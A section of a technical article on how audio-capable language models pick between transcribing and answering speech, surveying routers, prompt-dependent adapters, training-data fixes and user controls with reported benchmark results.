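Routers can also select which part of a recording the model hears. Yin, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Focus Then Listen*, split each recording into a speech track and a track with all other sounds. A language model reads the user's typed instruction and chooses speech, non-speech or, for tasks that need both, the full mixture. If it chooses a single track, the system blends that track with the original recording:

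new sound = α × chosen track + (1 − α) × original recording

The value of α is 0.5 for speech and 0.9 for other sounds. The original is included to restore details that separation may have damaged, but it also limits the harm from a wrong choice. A model given the speech track by mistake still receives the other sounds at a lower volume.

Routing helped most when the unwanted sound was loud. With noise 10 decibels louder than the speech, it reduced Qwen3-Omni's WER from 20.4% to 18.6%. On clean speech, the WER was slightly higher with routing (2.23%, against 2.16% without). The gains were larger for naming everyday sounds while someone was talking. With the speech 10 decibels louder than the sounds, routing raised Qwen3-Omni's score from 31.3% to 37.3%.

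The researchers also tried different routers on 130 questions about speech and 130 about other sounds. Routing made little difference on the speech questions. The table gives Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on the questions about other sounds, with the relevant sound ranging from 10 decibels louder to 10 decibels quieter than the speech.

| Router | Chose the right track | 10 dB | 5 dB | 0 dB | −5 dB | −10 dB |
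|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.4% | 38.5% | 37.7% | 36.2% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 35.4% | 38.5% | 37.7% | 36.2% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47.7% | 42.3% | 43.1% | 40.0% | 39.2% | 38.5% |
| Always right | 100% | 42.3% | 40.8% | 40.0% | 39.2% | 38.5% |

Qwen3-8B always chose the mixture, which is the unchanged recording, so it had no effect. GPT-5.2 picked the right track for fewer than half of the questions but did at least as well as a perfect router. Yin and colleagues suggest that reasoning about sound is sensitive to distortion and missing context, so the separated track isn't always better. However, GPT-5.2's advantage at 5 decibels is only three questions.

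This router chooses the content for a task that the user has already stated, so the results don't show whether it could choose a mode. The keyboard recording would be a difficult case for it because the user typed no prompt, the question is in the speech, and the content is in the other sounds. If the router chose the non-speech track, the question would nearly disappear. Only the full mixture keeps both the question and the other sounds.

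The router in *Enhancing Speech Large Language Models with Prompt-Aware Mixture of Audio Encoders* (2025) also depends on a typed prompt to infer the task. It uses different audio encoders for transcribing speech, checking the number of speakers and captioning.

### Adapters that depend on the prompt

Another approach changes the model's parameters to suit the request. WavLLM, from 2024, uses LoRA's small added matrices. Hu and colleagues had noticed that strong LoRA matrices help with familiar speech tasks but make the model worse at complex instructions. They therefore added a small network that reads the prompt and adjusts the strength:

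output = W₀ · x + r ⊙ (B · A · x)

Here x is the layer's input, W₀ is the original matrix, and A and B are the added matrices. The network computes r, a list of 4,096 multipliers, from the prompt, and ⊙ multiplies each value by the corresponding multiplier in r.

The improvement was small compared with the effect of the training data. The researchers counted how often the model followed each part of an instruction that combined several tasks, such as transcribing a conversation and answering a question about it.

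| Version of WavLLM | Instructions followed |
|---|---|
| Trained on single tasks only | 26.25% |
| Trained on single and combined tasks together | 85.50% |
| Trained on single tasks, then on both kinds | 90.25% |
| The same, with multipliers that depend on the prompt | 92.75% |

When a user asked for several things, the version trained only on single tasks often did just one of them. For example, it might transcribe and stop. Examples of combined tasks corrected most of these failures, and the adjustable strength added only 2.5 points.

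*SkillFormer* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system with six adapters trained on different groups of questions, such as those about music, sound events or tone of voice. For each new question, a router selects two adapters and sets the weight of each.

On Qwen2.5-Omni, this raised average accuracy over three benchmarks from 59.3% to 63.4%. Using all six adapters equally gave 61.7%, and choosing them at random gave 60.9%, so the router's choices accounted for 1.7 points of the gain. Without any supervision on which adapter to use, the router learned to give one of them 68% of the weight on music questions.

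The router's only input is the question, so it has no basis for routing a recording sent without one. The attention-head masks described earlier don't need a question, but somebody has to choose the mask. All of these methods improve how a model carries out a task once something else has identified it, but they don't identify the task when the user hasn't stated it.

### Training against mode errors

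*Voxtral* reports a mode error caused by the training data. The developers trained the model to answer spoken questions using typed questions converted into synthetic speech. The model then handled real voices badly, especially accented ones, and its most common error was to transcribe a question instead of answering it.

The developers attribute this to poor generalisation from synthetic speech. A more specific explanation is that the model used the type of voice as a cue. If real voices appeared mainly in transcription examples and synthetic ones in conversations, the model could have learned to treat a real voice as a sign that the user wanted a transcript.

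The solution in *Voxtral* fits this explanation. The developers searched long recordings of real speech for questions that general knowledge could answer, extracted them and had a language model write the answers. Human voices then appeared in both modes. The paper's analyses cover other design choices, so they don't show how much this reduced the error.

The same approach works for other misleading cues. If a feature of the input shouldn't determine the mode, the training data should pair that feature with more than one mode. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* describes a similar method for cleaned-up transcripts. The developers took recordings that already had ordinary transcripts and had a language model write cleaned versions. An instruction in each training example determines which kind of transcript is correct, so the model can't infer this from the recording alone.

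A model trained on Voxtral's examples can still infer the mode from whether there is typed text, a cue Qwen2-Audio may also rely on. To weaken this cue, developers could add recordings of people talking to each other, with no typed text, where the correct response is a summary or a clarifying question. They could also add spoken questions with an irrelevant typed note, where the correct response is still to answer the question.

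The mix of training tasks matters too. Voxtral's developers pre-trained it on equal amounts of two patterns, marked by different tokens. In one, the text after a recording was its transcript, and in the other, it was whatever came next in the conversation. They found the balance essential because the transcripts improved transcription and the continuations prepared the model for questions and dialogue.

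Kong and colleagues compared adding Audex's abilities in stages with training them all at once. The two versions did almost equally well at transcription and at answering questions about audio. But in a test of finding facts in very long texts, the staged version scored 99.3% and the other 6.0%. The comparisons show that the mixture affects a model's abilities, but not which mixture leads to the best choices, because neither measured mode errors.

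### Correcting a response as it forms

Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR also learned from four specialised teacher models, for transcription, speaker labels, audio understanding, and text and dialogue. The developers assigned each training example to the teacher for its task. The model wrote a response, and the teacher scored every token of it:

penalty = ρ − ln ρ − 1, where ρ = teacher's probability / model's probability

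If the model and the teacher give a token the same probability, ρ is 1 and the penalty is 0. Suppose the task is transcription, the speaker asks a question, and the model starts to answer it with a word it gives a 50% probability. If the transcription teacher gives that word only 0.5%, ρ is 0.01 and the penalty is about 3.6. The penalty therefore corrects the model at the point where it leaves the intended mode. Standard training on correct transcripts wouldn't do this, because those transcripts don't include the model's own false starts. The method requires a teacher that makes the right choice, and developers who know which task each example calls for.

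Preference training could also target mode errors, but Voxtral's reward model used only text. Voxtral produced two responses to each input, and the reward model ranked them using a transcript in place of the recording. A transcribed question looks like a typed one, so the reward model will probably rank an answer higher. It also has no audio cues to indicate that someone was talking to another person in the room.

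A version aimed at mode errors would include the product's context and use pairs of responses that differ in mode. For a spoken question, the preferred response would be a plain transcript in a dictation app and a helpful answer in a general assistant. Training on only one of these cases would teach the model a new fixed habit rather than how to choose between modes.

### Controls for the user

Sometimes only the user knows the right mode. Someone who records a grandparent speaking a Chinese dialect may want the exact words for a family archive or a Mandarin translation to send to a cousin. Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR lets the user request either one with an explicit task instruction.

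A selector brings back the older kind of mode error, in which the user forgets the current state. People who leave an app in translation mode will get a translation the next day. A key that keeps a mode on only while the user holds it down reduces this risk. Li and colleagues used such a key for commands in their dictation study. If the setting persists, a label such as "Transcribing" or "Answering" beside the microphone lets the user notice a mistake before speaking.

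When the assistant chooses the mode, making mistakes easy to correct can help as much as guessing better. In the hypothetical dictation app described earlier, transcribing a spoken question has a 21% chance of being wrong. With penalties of 10 for a wrong guess and 2 for a clarifying question, the expected penalty for transcribing is about 2.1, so asking is slightly better. If an "Answer this" button below each transcribed question reduces the penalty for a wrong guess to 3, the expected penalty falls to about 0.6, and the app should transcribe without asking.

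An assistant that replies to speech should also keep the transcript, because an app can't recover the user's exact words from an answer. A user who wanted dictation then doesn't have to repeat everything, and the app can still produce an answer from the transcript at any time.

### Dictation, open-ended chat and a camera assistant

A dedicated transcription model is the best choice for dictation, because the developer knows the mode in advance and dictation doesn't need conversational ability. The model should clean up the text itself, as the Message version of Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR does, or a check should compare the tidied text with the raw transcript. Users can press a separate key for spoken commands and questions to an assistant.

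Developers can't set a single mode this way for an open-ended chat assistant, because one user may ask a question aloud and the next may upload an interview. The assistant depends mainly on training examples in which the correct mode varies while misleading cues stay the same. Developers can add hidden tags where the interface makes the task clear, such as when a user presses a "Transcribe file" button. In other cases, the assistant should make its best guess, offer a quick way to switch modes, and ask first when a mistake would be hard to undo.

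A camera assistant falls between the two. Its purpose narrows the possibilities, so a system prompt can set a sensible default, such as describing the scene for a blind user or explaining the exercise in a homework app. But the same user may point the camera at a menu, a rash and a broken lamp within an hour. A short first response with buttons such as "Read the text" and "How do I fix this?" would let the user change the mode without typing. All the router and adapter experiments described above used sound, so they offer little guidance on whether a camera assistant could choose the mode by itself.
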